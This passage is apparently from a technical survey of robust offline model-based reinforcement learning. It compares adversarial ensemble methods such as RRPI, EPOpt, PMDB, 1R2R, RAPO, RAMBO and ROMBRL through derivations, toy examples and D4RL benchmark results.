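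Lin and colleagues prove that this backup is still a γ-contraction, so it shrinks errors on each pass, as the ordinary robust backup does. If two critics differ by at most 0.5 everywhere, so do their values V. Taking an expectation or a minimum cannot widen that difference, and discounting then shrinks it.

A further theorem shows that solving the penalised problem repeatedly produces policies that converge to an optimal robust policy for the original problem. The procedure starts with a reference policy that gives every action some probability, solves the penalised problem exactly, makes the solution the new reference policy, and repeats. The worst-case return without the penalty never falls between rounds. Keeping the old policy incurs no penalty, so the new policy's penalised worst-case return must be at least as high as the old policy's worst-case return, and removing the penalty cannot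 lower the new policy's return.

The program that Lin and colleagues run differs from the procedure in these theorems. It selects the ensemble member with the smallest one-step target, which they describe as a lightweight proxy for robust dynamic programming. For the rectangular set that the members define, this choice is in fact exact if the critic and the expected values are exact, because no mixture of members can have a lower expected value than the lowest member. The gap lies in those conditions:

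- The contraction theorem concerns the largest error over all states and actions. The critic network instead minimises an average squared error over recorded and simulated transitions, and can get worse elsewhere while it does so.
- The improvement theorem requires an exact solution in every round, whereas the program makes approximate network updates and moves on. It also estimates expected values from samples.

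The program also caps the critic at 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99, to prevent overestimation early in training. The cap is needed because even the lowest target is too high if the critic overrates every member's next state.

To isolate the effect of the minimum, Lin and colleagues replaced the worst member with a randomly sampled one. They used 18 datasets from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark with three simulated robots. The table gives the percentage drop in score and, in brackets, the factor by which the standard deviation rose. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, and "replay" data come from the training process.

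| Dataset | Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.4% (7.4×) | 71.9% (1.4×) | 4.3% (2.5×) |
| Medium | 12.4% (3.9×) | 10.9% (16.1×) | 17.1% (17.1×) |
| Expert | 1.2% (2.2×) | 5.3% (7.1×) | 4.1% (6.3×) |
| Medium-expert | 7.8% (2.4×) | 10.3% (33.7×) | 14.7% (2.7×) |
| Medium-replay | 10.7% (2.3×) | 9.1% (25.3×) | 31.5% (3.8×) |
| Full-replay | 4.6% (4.2×) | 7.8% (18.1×) | 17.1% (19.0×) |

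The score fell on every dataset, with a median drop of 9.7%. Some of the increases in variability are large in relative terms because they start from almost nothing. The 33.7-fold rise, for example, takes the standard deviation from 0.3 points to about 10, on a scale where an expert policy scores 100. That increase still makes training less reliable for anyone who can deploy only one trained policy.

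The ablation is good evidence that taking the minimum over the ensemble contributes to RRPI's performance. It is weaker evidence that the worst member resembles the way the real system would fail, since any method that lowers values where members disagree might produce a similar gain. Lin and colleagues find that the critic's estimates drop sharply where disagreement spikes, which is consistent with both explanations of the gain. The tests also use the same simulated systems that produced the data, so they measure robustness to estimation error but not to deployment shift.

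### How a hard minimum magnifies errors

Taking the minimum of the critic's estimates tends to select one that is too low. Suppose the next states predicted by five members all have the same true value, and the critic's errors on them are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest estimate will be about 0.12 too low on average. This hardly matters in one backup, but if the same bias recurs at every step, it is multiplied by γ/(1 − γ), which makes the final value about 11.5 too low when γ is 0.99. Errors on similar states are usually similar, so the real effect should be much smaller where members agree, and is most likely to matter where their predictions differ widely.

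Underestimates can also persist, because the policy avoids states that the critic underrates, so the program simulates fewer rollouts there and has less chance to correct the estimates. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (Qiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports severe underestimation in the method of Rigter and colleagues, where the critic also guides an adversarial model. In Cartpole and Pendulum, REAL's adversary doesn't rely on a critic and learns from the total return of simulated rollouts instead. Those returns are noisy, however, and the adversary has to adjust whenever the ensemble changes.

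The number of members implicitly determines how pessimistic the training is. If the members' targets followed a normal distribution, the lowest would be on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean with three members, 1.16 with five, 1.54 with ten and 2.51 with 100.

Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Data Augmentation*, separate the degree of pessimism from the number of models. They train 100 models, draw only ten candidate next states from the ensemble at each step, and keep the second-lowest. Under the same normal distribution, that candidate is about 1.0 standard deviation below the mean, whatever the size of the ensemble. Their method also subtracts a penalty for predicted noise, so we can't tell from its scores how much the selection rule contributes.

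Keeping the second-lowest candidate also guards against a single bad network. If four members give targets near 10 and a badly trained fifth gives −50, a hard minimum uses −50, while the second-lowest target is near 10. Under a hard minimum, a member that predicts disaster after every action also gives all policies the same worst-case return, as an unsolvable level would, so the agent has nothing to learn from. But keeping the second-lowest candidate, like discarding networks after training, can also remove a low target that is correct.

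REAL and RRPI can also switch members at every step, which causes a problem within rollouts in addition to the excess caution already described. When member A produces a strange state and member B takes over, B must predict from a state that may be unlike anything in its training data. The adversary then chooses among unreliable predictions, and the one it chooses becomes the input for the next step.

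A program could instead simulate a complete rollout in each member and train on the rollout with the lowest return. With five members, it would throw away four of every five rollouts. It would also lose the protection that switching between members gives when different networks are accurate in different regions.

### The rules applied to the three models

In the example of models A, B and C, the safe action returns 6 under every model, while the risky one returns 10, 9 and 2. The episode ends after one choice, so each model's target is its predicted return.

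| Selection rule | Target for safe | Target for risky | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest member | 6 | 2 | Safe |
| ε-random, ε = 0.3 | 6 | 3.5 | Safe |
| ε-random, ε = 0.6 | 6 | 5 | Safe |
| ε-random, ε = 0.9 | 6 | 6.5 | Risky |
| Second-lowest member | 6 | 9 | Risky |
| Largest positive value loss | 6 | 10 | Risky |

Under the ε-random adversary, the safe action is no longer the better choice once ε exceeds 0.8. The second-lowest rule ignores C completely, which leaves out a much larger share of the set with three models than with ten candidates.

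For positive value loss, suppose the critic initially values the risky action at 7. The losses are 3 in A, 2 in B and 0 in C, so training uses A's target of 10 and gives the same result as nominal training in A. Minimizing the largest exact regret would produce yet another policy, because each action alone has a largest regret of 4 and choosing between them with equal probability reduces it to 2.

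RRPI shifts the policy toward the safe action gradually. If α is 4 and the initial policy chooses each action half the time, the probability of choosing the safe action rises to 73%, 88% and 95% over the first three rounds. The worst-case return rises from 4 to 4.9, 5.5 and 5.8, as the improvement theorem requires.

If the ensemble gains a badly trained model D, which predicts a return of 1 for the safe action and 1.5 for the risky one, the lowest-member rule switches to the risky action, because D now sets both minimums. Model C still predicts that this action will lower the return by 4 points, but its prediction no longer affects the choice.

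## Training against the worst fraction or a reweighted mixture of models

In the four-model example, taking the minimum left out C's low prediction for the risky action. An adversary that uses more than one low-return model takes that prediction into account. The two lowest returns average 3.5 for the safe action (1 and 6) and 1.75 for the risky one (1.5 and 2), so training against the worst half of the ensemble selects the safe action again.

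An adversary between the average and the minimum over models needs a probability for each model. As Rigter (2022) explains in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, a robust objective, which uses the minimum, needs only a list of plausible systems, but it may sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases to improve a very unlikely one. A risk-sensitive objective takes into account how likely each case is.

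Designers choose the probabilities of simulators, but they usually weight learned networks equally, so each network's weight depends on how many were trained and not on how likely it is to be right. If three more networks agreed with A, the minimum for the risky action would still be 2, but the average over the worst two thirds of the ensemble would rise from 5.5 to 7.75, making the risky action look better than the safe one.

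### EPOpt: the worst fraction of simulated trajectories

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, trained policies for a one-legged hopper and a running cheetah on simulators with different physical parameters. The designer specifies a distribution over torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. The objective is CVaR, here the average return over the worst fraction ε of simulators. Each iteration has three steps:

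1. The program draws 240 sets of parameters and runs the policy once in each simulator, for up to 1,000 time steps.
2. It ranks the 240 trajectories by return and keeps the worst fraction ε.
3. It updates the policy on those trajectories alone, using an ordinary policy-gradient method.

With ε at 0.1, the policy learns from 24 trajectories per iteration. Each simulator keeps its parameters for the whole trajectory, so the adversary can't switch between simulators at each step. Ranking single trajectories only approximates ranking simulators, because a trajectory can also go badly after an unlucky start.

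Using a small ε from the start made training unstable. The updates mostly made bad trajectories less likely, and the policy explored too little to find good ones. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore trained on all trajectories for 100 iterations, then on only the worst fraction for another 100. The table shows how the resulting hopper policies performed across a grid of physical parameters.

| Training | Mean return | Standard deviation | 10th percentile |
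|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average parameters | 1,710 | 1,140 | 414 |
| All trajectories (ε = 1) | 3,224 | 1,060 | 1,354 |
| Worst half | 3,122 | 1,009 | 1,196 |
| Worst fifth | 3,097 | 665 | 1,833 |
| Worst tenth | 3,063 | 579 | 2,848 |
| Worst twentieth | 2,889 | 502 | 2,633 |

Training on many simulators raised the mean. Adding the adversary with ε at 0.1 more than doubled the 10th percentile but lowered the mean by 5%. Halving ε to 0.05 lowered both figures, perhaps because only 12 trajectories remained for each update. On the cheetah task, the policy trained with ε at 0.1 also did well across the whole range of parameters.

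Rajeswaran and colleagues then gave every training hopper the same torso mass and varied only the other parameters. The policy still worked across a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when mass had varied in training. Some of the robustness therefore extended to a parameter that did not vary in the ensemble.

EPOpt can also refit its distribution over model parameters to the system where the policy will run. After each trial there, it samples many sets of parameters, weights each one by its prior probability and by how well it explains the recorded transitions, and fits a new distribution to the weighted sets. In one test, the target hopper's mass and friction were far from the initial distribution. After 5 trials the return exceeded 2,500, which roughly means hopping to the end of the episode without falling, and after 11 trials the policy was good. The same policy-gradient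 method without this procedure would have needed more than 20,000 trajectories.

This step addresses deployment shift directly because it uses data from the deployed system. But the test was favourable, because the target was another simulator from the same family and some parameter setting matched it exactly. The refit also takes a lot of computation when there are many parameters, and it works poorly if the initial distribution gives the true values a very low probability.

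### PMDB: the second-lowest of ten random draws

Rajeswaran and colleagues hoped that learned neural networks would eventually replace the physics simulator. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (Guo, Shao and Geng, 2022) uses an ensemble of learned networks. In its method, PMDB, the adversary can choose a model by rank instead of always taking the one with the lowest value. At each step, PMDB draws N members from the ensemble at random, with replacement. It computes the expected value of the next state under each one and uses the k-th lowest. Guo and colleagues set N to 10 and k to 2 for all their benchmark tasks.

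They prove that this procedure is equivalent to ordinary training in a single system whose dynamics are a reweighted average of the members. With a large ensemble, let F be the fraction of members that are worse for the current policy than a given member. That member's weight is then proportional to

F^(k−1) × (1 − F)^(N−k)

With the default settings, this weight is F(1 − F)⁸, which is highest when F is 1/9. A member in the middle of the ranking gets about 5% of the peak weight, and the very worst members also get little weight. A single broken network in a large ensemble therefore has limited influence. The value of a policy falls as N grows and rises with k. Setting both to 1 gives the average over the ensemble, and increasing N with k fixed at 1 moves the value toward the minimum.

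Guo and colleagues also object to fixing an uncertainty set before training. If a set contains the true dynamics with 95% probability, its worst case is a valid lower bound on the policy's performance at least 95% of the time. But the trained policy may also perform above this bound on many systems outside the set, so the bound may hold far more often than 95% of the time and be more cautious than the designer intended. The ideal set would depend on the policy, and PMDB partly achieves this by re-ranking the members whenever the policy and critic change.

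The next table gives scores on the "medium" datasets for three values of k, with N = 10. Each cell shows the score in the system that produced the data, followed by the score against the adversary.

| k | Hopper | Walker | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 106.2 / 91.6 | 82.6 / 33.3 | 70.7 / 63.1 |
| 2 | 106.8 / 105.2 | 94.2 / 77.2 | 75.6 / 67.3 |
| 3 | 90.8 / 106.6 | 105.1 / 82.5 | 77.3 / 70.1 |

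The score against the adversary rises with k, as the theory predicts, and is below the real score in eight of the nine cases. In the ninth, the hopper with k at 3, it is 16 points above the real score, and the real scores vary widely between training runs. A designer who chose k by the score against the adversary would pick 3 for all three robots and would learn only from tests in the real system that this was a mistake for the hopper.

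The policies did more than imitate the data: on the cheetah dataset, PMDB scored 75.6, while the best recorded trajectory scored 45.0. During training, the ensemble members' disagreement on the states the policy visited fell sharply, then slowly rose. Guo and colleagues conclude that the policy first returned to familiar states and later moved away from them, relying on the models to generalise.

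Lin and colleagues' method, RRPI, uses the same kind of KL penalty as PMDB but takes the lowest target, whereas PMDB takes the second-lowest of ten. In tests without deployment shift, Lin and colleagues report average scores over 18 datasets of 89.1 for RRPI and 88.2 for PMDB. RRPI did better on 11 of the datasets, including five of the six hopper datasets and five of the six walker ones, while PMDB did better on five of the six cheetah datasets. Lin and colleagues suggest that using the worst case improves resilience to extreme transitions. The evidence is weak, because the average gap is under one point and PMDB with k = 3 beats RRPI on the medium walker dataset, 105.1 to 97.5.

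### 1R2R: caution about noise as well as ignorance

PMDB compares the members by their expected values, so it is risk-neutral towards noise in the system. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) introduces 1R2R, which is risk-averse towards both this noise and uncertainty about the dynamics. It samples next states from the whole ensemble, and the critic estimates the value of each. With CVaR at level α, the rollout continues from a random state among the worst fraction α. A second version uses the Wang risk measure, which shifts probability towards low-value states without excluding high-value ones.

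CVaR is also a worst case over an uncertainty set. It equals the lowest expected value an adversary can produce by reweighting the outcomes, multiplying the probability of each by at most 1/α. With α = 2/3 and three equally likely models, no model's weight can exceed 1/2. Against the risky action, the adversary puts half the weight on C and half on B, which gives the average of 5.5 above.

Rigter and colleagues show that if the members' means are normally distributed and each member predicts Gaussian noise, the penalty depends on the square root of the sum of the two variances. For example, if the means have a standard deviation of 4, the noise has a standard deviation of 3, and the value of the next state rises by 1 for each unit of the state, CVaR at level 0.1 is 8.8 below the mean value. It would be 7.0 below without noise and 5.3 below if the members agreed perfectly.

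In one test, an agent has to convert 100 units of one currency into another before a deadline while the exchange rate varies randomly. Its dataset comes from a random policy. Risk aversion raised the average over the worst 10% of episodes from 31.4 to 64.0 but lowered the overall average from 99.7 to 78.8. A version with one network instead of an ensemble had almost the same results, 61.3 for the worst 10% and 80.1 overall, so nearly all the caution in this task was a response to randomness in the exchange rate rather than to disagreement among models.

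The ensemble matters more in the deterministic D4RL tasks. Training diverged on some datasets when risk aversion was removed, and became unstable on some when only one network was used. However, Rigter and colleagues tuned the risk-aversion level and rollout length by testing policies in the real environment, which is impossible with only a fixed dataset.

1R2R applies the risk measure at every step, while EPOpt applies it to whole trajectories. If each of 100 steps adds an independent, normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to the return, the worst 10% of episodes average about −17.5. Averaging the worst 10% at every step instead gives a total of about −175. Rigter and colleagues accept this extra caution because it discourages the policy from leaving the data at any step. Judging whole trajectories would also require long rollouts, in which a learned model's errors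 accumulate. EPOpt's simulators don't lose accuracy as a trajectory gets longer.

Risk estimates can be wrong, particularly when the policy moves away from the data. Yoo and Woo (2025), in *Model Risk-sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, address this by optimising against the worst case of the risk over a set, so the objective again takes a minimum, now outside the risk measure.

### RAPO: Boltzmann weights from a KL budget

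Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization (RAPO), the method of Kim and Sreenath, uses every model in the ensemble but gives more weight to the harmful ones. The ensemble members are simulators with different physical parameters, not networks trained on data, so the results concern changes in those parameters at deployment. RAPO starts from prior weights ρ₁, …, ρ_K for the K members. To score member k, it simulates one step in that member from a batch of recent states and actions, then averages the critic's values of the next states. A low score hₖ means that the member is bad for the current policy.

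The adversary chooses new weights w that sum to 1 and minimise the average score Σ wₖhₖ. Without a further limit it would put all the weight on the lowest-scoring member. The limit is a budget κ on the KL divergence from the prior:

Σ wₖ log(wₖ/ρₖ) ≤ κ

The method of Lagrange multipliers turns the two constraints into terms of one expression, with a multiplier λ for the budget and ν for the sum. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero:

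hₖ + λ[log(wₖ/ρₖ) + 1] + ν = 0

Solving for the logarithm gives log(wₖ/ρₖ) = −hₖ/λ − 1 − ν/λ. The last two terms are the same for every member, so they only rescale the weights until they sum to 1. With β = 1/λ, the solution is

wₖ = ρₖ exp(−βhₖ) / Σⱼ ρⱼ exp(−βhⱼ)

These are called Boltzmann weights, after the formula in physics that gives states with lower energy a higher probability. When β is 0, they equal the prior. As β grows, the weight concentrates on the lowest score, and the KL divergence rises steadily unless all the scores are equal. The program can therefore find the β at which the divergence equals the budget by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. With K equally weighted members, the divergence can't exceed log K, so any larger budget gives the minimum score and has no matching β, although Kim and Sreenath state that every finite budget has one.

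A fixed budget makes the weights independent of the scale of the rewards. If all scores shrink tenfold, β grows tenfold and the weights stay the same. The adversary therefore uses its whole budget even when the scores differ only because of random error. Kim and Sreenath reduce this problem by smoothing the scores over successive updates.

Unlike a hard minimum, the reweighted average does not automatically become more pessimistic as members are added. If the scores of many equally weighted members follow a normal distribution, it is √(2κ) standard deviations below the ordinary average, however many members there are. In tests on four simulated robots, raising the number of simulators from 4 to 16 improved the normalised return on every robot, for example from 0.50 to 0.62 for a four-legged one. Going from 16 to 32 changed it by at most 0.02.

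### The second adversary and the ablations

The Boltzmann weights are the same for every state and action, so on their own they define an adversary within the mixture set. RAPO adds a second adversary that acts separately at each state and action, as in a rectangular set. The program samples m next states from the weighted mixture of simulators, and this adversary gives more probability to those with low value V, in proportion to exp(−ηV). It has its own KL budget, ε (unrelated to EPOpt's ε). The resulting robust value is

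max over η > 0 of [ −(1/η) log(average of exp(−ηV)) − ε/η ]

The best η differs for each state and action and would be slow to compute every time, so a network called AdvNet predicts it and a bisection step adjusts the prediction to the budget. Small errors in η matter little because they lower the expression from its maximum only in proportion to the square of the error. Taking the lowest of the m sampled values stays within the budget only if ε is at least log m, or about 2.8 for 16 samples.

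Kim and Sreenath removed each part of their method in turn. They trained with physical parameters between 0.8 and 1.2 times their normal values and tested from 0.5 to 1.5, changing mass, inertia, friction or motor torque one at a time. For a two-legged walker, the full method and the version without Boltzmann weights performed similarly between 0.9 and 1.1. Outside that range, the full method's performance declined less than that of any reduced version, and the version with both parts removed declined most steeply. The pattern was similar for a hopper, a cheetah and the four-legged robot.

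These results support the reweighting more clearly than they support the second adversary. Without Boltzmann weights, the program samples all simulators equally, and the critic's values stay low for parameters outside the training range. The version without AdvNet still approximates η, using a limited number of root-finding steps, so that comparison tests AdvNet against a slower method and doesn't test the effect of removing the second adversary. Kim and Sreenath also test the full method on a simulated quadrotor with a payload and bound how much it can lose when the nominal model is correct.

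The same formula for the weights would work for learned networks, because its derivation doesn't require the models to be simulators, but the networks' prior weights would be hard to justify.

### How much pessimism changes the choice

In the original example with models A, B and C, the safe action has a value of 6 under any weights. The risky action returns 10, 9 and 2 under the three models respectively, and the table shows its value against different adversaries.

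| Adversary | Weight on C | Value of risky action | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (average) | 0.33 | 7.0 | Risky |
| Boltzmann, β = 0.05 | 0.42 | 6.3 | Risky |
| Boltzmann, β = 0.1 | 0.51 | 5.6 | Safe |
| Worst two thirds | 0.50 | 5.5 | Safe |
| Fourth-lowest of ten draws | 0.44 | 5.9 | Safe |
| Second-lowest of ten draws | 0.90 | 2.7 | Safe |
| Minimum | 1.00 | 2.0 | Safe |

With β at 0.05, the weights on A, B and C are about 0.28, 0.30 and 0.42, and the KL divergence from equal weights is 0.017. Raising β to 0.1 increases the divergence to 0.07, and the safe action is then the better choice. The better action changes at a divergence of about 0.038, far below the 1.1 needed to reach the minimum over the three models. With CVaR, it changes when the worst fraction falls below three quarters.

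The second-lowest of ten random draws from the three models is usually C, because C appears at least twice about 90% of the time. This rule is therefore almost as pessimistic as taking the minimum, whereas taking the second-lowest of the three models themselves ignored C. Taking the fifth-lowest draw would usually select B, so the risky action would be worth 7.6, more than under the plain average.

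The models fit the data about equally well, so the data cannot determine whether the KL budget should be 0.03, which favours the risky action, or 0.05, which favours the safe one.

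## Retraining the models to lower the policy's value

The adversaries described so far select or reweight predictions that the ensemble already makes. If all five members predict that a robot will keep its footing on a wet floor, these adversaries cannot make it slip. An adversary can produce outcomes that no member predicts by retraining the networks, starting from the parameters fitted to the data and adjusting them so that the current policy does worse. The uncertainty set then consists of all the models that still fit the data well enough.

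### RAMBO's uncertainty set and model gradient

RAMBO, the method of Rigter and colleagues in which the model is its own adversary, takes this approach. Its uncertainty set contains all dynamics P that satisfy

average over recorded (s, a) of TV(P̂(·|s, a), P(·|s, a))² ≤ ξ

Here P̂ is the nominal model, and TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event. The limit ξ sets the size of the set. Because ξ limits an average, the adversary can spread its changes out or concentrate them. With ξ at 0.01, the adversary can shift a probability of 0.1 at every recorded state-action pair, or completely replace the predictions at 1% of the pairs. A change at one recorded pair leaves less room for changes at the others, so the set is not rectangular. Changes at pairs outside the dataset don't count towards the limit.

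RAMBO searches this set by gradient descent. For a model with parameters φ, the gradient of the policy's return is the expected value of

[r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)] × ∇ log P(s′, r | s, a)

over rollouts of the current policy in the current model. The term in square brackets is the advantage. It measures how much better an outcome is than the critic expected for that state and action. The second factor is the change in φ that would make this outcome more likely. Descent therefore makes good outcomes less likely and bad ones more likely.

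The formula has the same form as the policy gradient, the standard rule for improving a policy from sampled actions, but its advantage term compares the outcomes of a single action instead of comparing actions. Subtracting Q(s, a) doesn't change the average gradient, because the probabilities of all outcomes always sum to 1.

For example, suppose the model predicts a next state with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, the reward is fixed, γ is 0.9, and each unit of the next state adds 1 to its value. A sampled next state of 12 has an advantage of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and a sample of 8 has an advantage of −1.8. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the predicted mean μ is (s′ − μ)/σ², which is 0.5 for the first sample and −0.5 for the second. Multiplying the advantage by the derivative gives 0.9 for both samples. The estimate from either sample is therefore that raising the mean by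 1 would raise the value by 0.9, so the adversary lowers the mean.

### Holding the model to the data

On its own, the model gradient would push the predictions down everywhere. RAMBO adds the ordinary likelihood loss, so the model minimises

λ × (return of the current policy) − (average log-probability of the recorded transitions)

Solving the problem exactly would require adjusting λ, the balance between the two terms, during training until the model met the limit ξ. Rigter and colleagues instead fix λ in advance, usually at 0.0003, and use the likelihood in place of the total variation distance. Their program therefore never computes ξ or checks whether the model is inside the set.

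A simplified calculation shows how the effect of λ depends on the amount of data. Suppose a region contains a fraction p of the recorded transitions, the noise variance is 1, and raising the predicted next state by one unit in that region raises the policy's return by 1. The loss is then lowest when the predicted mean is λ/p below the recorded mean. With λ at 0.0003, the prediction is 0.03 too low in a region with 1% of the data and 3 too low in a region with 0.01%. In a region without data, the loss has no minimum. Real networks share parameters across regions, so fitting the data in one region also limits how far predictions can shift in nearby regions.

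Rigter and colleagues demonstrate the effect in a system with one state variable, where higher states earn more reward. Actions can range from −1 to 1, but the dataset contains only those between −0.3 and 0.3. The nominal model extrapolated an upward trend, and the policy trained on it selected an action close to 1. After 15 iterations of RAMBO with a larger λ of 0.03, the model still fitted the recorded actions but predicted low states for all others. The policy then selected an action of about 0.3, the best one in the data.

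### The training loop and the role of the ensemble

RAMBO starts from five fitted networks, trained and selected as in MBPO. For the simulated robots in D4RL, it also trains the initial policy to imitate the recorded actions. It then repeats the following steps 2,000 times:

1. Starting from recorded states, the program simulates rollouts of two or five steps with the current policy. It picks one of the five networks at random for each rollout.
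2. It updates the policy and the critic 1,000 times, on batches that are half recorded and half simulated.
3. It updates the networks 1,000 times. Each update uses 256 recorded transitions for the likelihood and 256 new simulated ones for the model gradient.

The adversary retrains all five networks, and the program never compares their predictions or looks for the worst member. The pessimism comes from this retraining, and the ensemble adds variety to the rollouts. Nothing in the loss keeps the networks' predictions different, so their disagreement after retraining no longer clearly shows where data are scarce.

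Because the networks start out as ordinary fitted models, pessimism also builds up gradually, which can make a good policy easier to find. In another small test, the dataset covered four narrow ranges of actions, with average rewards of 1, 0.5, 1.25 and 1.5. RAMBO still overrated actions outside these ranges after 5 iterations, but by iteration 50 it had corrected this and found the best range. The comparison method, COMBO, lowers the critic's estimates for unfamiliar actions from the beginning. This created dips in the estimates between the ranges, and in one run the policy got stuck in the range with an average reward of 1.25. Over 20 runs, RAMBO's average reward was 1.49 and COMBO's was 1.41.

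### RAMBO without the adversary

RAMBO's scores on 12 D4RL datasets total 826, compared with 694 when λ is set to 0, which removes the adversary, and the rollout lengths stay the same. But this difference overstates the adversary's contribution. For each dataset, Rigter and colleagues tried three settings in the real simulator and reported the best one. One of the three had no adversary, and it scored best on 4 of the 12 datasets. They also selected settings without the simulator, based on low and stable critic estimates. New training runs with those settings scored 785 in total.

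Two of the three settings differ only in λ, and both use five-step rollouts. Each table cell gives the score with the adversary, then the score without it.

| Dataset | Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.2 / 40.0 | 21.3 / 15.1 | 0.2 / 11.5 |
| Medium | 77.6 / 75.5 | 92.8 / 47.5 | 76.8 / 86.9 |
| Medium-replay | 68.9 / 64.7 | 93.5 / 36.7 | 62.1 / 85.0 |
| Medium-expert | 93.7 / 92.9 | 83.3 / 77.6 | 31.7 / 50.8 |

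The adversary helped on every hopper dataset, hurt on every walker dataset and made little difference on the cheetah datasets. It raised the average score by 4.7 points, but with two of the hopper datasets excluded, it lowered the average. Some of the walker scores vary so much between runs that their differences may be due to chance. On six maze tasks with a four-legged robot, the total score was 67 with the adversary and 46 without it, and the whole difference came from one maze.

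All these tests use the simulators that produced the data, so they concern estimation error. The results suggest that retraining can prevent serious failures where a policy would otherwise exploit the model, as it probably did for the hopper. The extra pessimism can make the policy worse where nominal training already works.

### What happens when λ is larger

Qiao and colleagues point out that 0.0003 is a very small value for λ, the weight on the adversarial term, and tested other values on nine D4RL datasets. Scores and critic estimates were nearly the same with λ at 0, 0.0003 and 0.005. At 0.05 and 0.1, the critic's estimates diverged and performance collapsed. The gradient of the adversarial term exploded on two datasets at 0.05 and on seven at 0.1.

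The first of these findings conflicts with the table above, where raising λ from 0 to 0.0003 nearly doubled the score on the medium hopper dataset. Qiao and colleagues used a different codebase and fewer training steps for RAMBO in their benchmark comparisons, which may explain the conflict. Both groups reported the collapse. Rigter and colleagues found that training could become unstable when λ was too high, with extremely negative critic estimates. They also found that the adversary had no effect when λ was too low.

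In the simplified calculation, raising λ from 0.0003 to 0.1 increases the error in a region with 1% of the data from 0.03 to 10, so the likelihood term no longer keeps the model accurate even where data exist. The critic can make this worse. The model's predictions shift towards states with low estimated values, and the critic then trains on rollouts through those states and lowers its estimates for the states that lead there. Qiao and colleagues argue that the model gradient pushes the model towards regions where the value drops sharply.

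Another possible cause is the second factor in the gradient. For a Gaussian, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the mean is typically about 1/σ in size. D4RL's robots follow deterministic dynamics, so a well-fitted network predicts very little noise (a small σ), and its updates can become very large. RAMBO rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard size, but this doesn't limit 1/σ. Rescaling also keeps the adversary's updates just as large when the possible outcomes hardly differ in value.

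### ROMBRL: the policy leads and the model follows

RAMBO alternates between updating the policy and updating the model, holding one fixed while it updates the other. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, object that the worst model depends on the policy, so updating the policy without accounting for how the model will change in response may be a mistake. They add that alternating updates can be unstable and have no formal guarantee of convergence. Their method, ROMBRL, treats training as a Stackelberg game, in which the policy, as leader, commits to a choice and the model, as follower, responds.

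A small example shows the difference. A policy sets a robot's speed x and the model sets the drag y, giving a return of 6x − x² − xy. The model's loss is this return plus a penalty of y²/2, because higher drag fits the data less well, so the model's best response to speed x is y = x. Alternating updates settle at x = y = 2, where neither side can improve by changing its own value alone, and the return is 4. A policy that acts as leader and anticipates the model's response instead maximises 6x − 2x², which gives x = 1.5 and a return of 4.5.

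For neural networks, the program has to estimate how the best response shifts when the policy changes. At the best response, the gradient of the model's loss L is zero, and it must stay zero as the policy's parameters θ change. Differentiating this condition gives

dφ*/dθ = −(∇²_φφ L)⁻¹ ∇²_φθ L

In the example, the second derivative with respect to drag is 1 and the mixed derivative is −1, so drag rises by 1 for each unit increase in speed. The policy update multiplies this rate by the model's effect on the return and adds the product to the ordinary policy gradient.

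ROMBRL also enforces its constraint instead of fixing a weight in advance. Its uncertainty set contains the models whose average KL divergence from the nominal model, over the recorded states and actions, is at most ε. The model's loss is

L = J + λ × (average KL divergence − ε)

Here J is the policy's return, and λ multiplies the data-fit term, whereas in RAMBO it multiplies the return. After each model update, λ rises if the divergence exceeds ε and falls if the divergence is smaller, with a minimum of zero. The policy update accounts for how the model and λ will respond. The learning rate must be highest for the model, lower for λ and lowest for the policy, so that the model can keep up with the policy.

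With a fixed constraint, however, anticipation makes no difference once the model has fully responded. If drag in the example has no penalty but can't exceed 2, the worst drag is 2 at every positive speed, and both kinds of policy settle at x = 2. Likewise, the correction to the policy gradient in ROMBRL's full update is zero when the model is exactly the worst one in the set, because the set's limits don't depend on the policy. So the correction can help only while the model lags behind the policy, which it probably does for much of training.

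### Making the second derivatives affordable

The matrix of second derivatives has one entry for every pair of model parameters. For a network with 100,000 parameters, that is 10 billion entries, and the program also has to invert the matrix. Chen and colleagues use two shortcuts.

They replace the second derivative of each log-probability with minus the product of its first derivatives. The two are equal on average when the outcomes come from the model itself. In the data-fit term, the outcomes come from the nominal model, so the error is zero at first and can grow as the adversary moves away from that model. In the return term, the error is negligible when most rewards are zero, but D4RL's walking robots receive a reward at every step.

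The program estimates the matrix from a small number of samples, so the result has a simple structure that makes it easy to invert. With one sample whose gradient is z, and a small constant c that keeps the matrix invertible, multiplying the inverse by a vector v gives

(cI + zzᵀ)⁻¹ v = (1/c) [v − z (z·v) / (c + z·z)]

This takes only two dot products, and the program never stores the full matrix. The Woodbury identity extends the formula to many samples. The amount of computation then grows linearly with the number of model parameters, whereas with direct inversion it would grow at least quadratically.

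Retraining also makes stored rollouts out of date, because an earlier version of the model generated them. RAMBO keeps only rollouts from recent iterations. ROMBRL simulates new rollouts in every iteration and uses them for several updates of the policy and the model, but ignores samples for which the policy or the model has already changed too much. Its critic still learns from older rollouts.

### Three update rules on one dataset

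Chen and colleagues compared three update rules on the medium walker dataset. Alternating updates with a fixed λ gave the lowest return. Accounting for the model's response in the policy update, still with a fixed λ, improved the return only slightly. The full method did much better than both, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the policy update has to account for how the constraint will adjust as well as how the model will.

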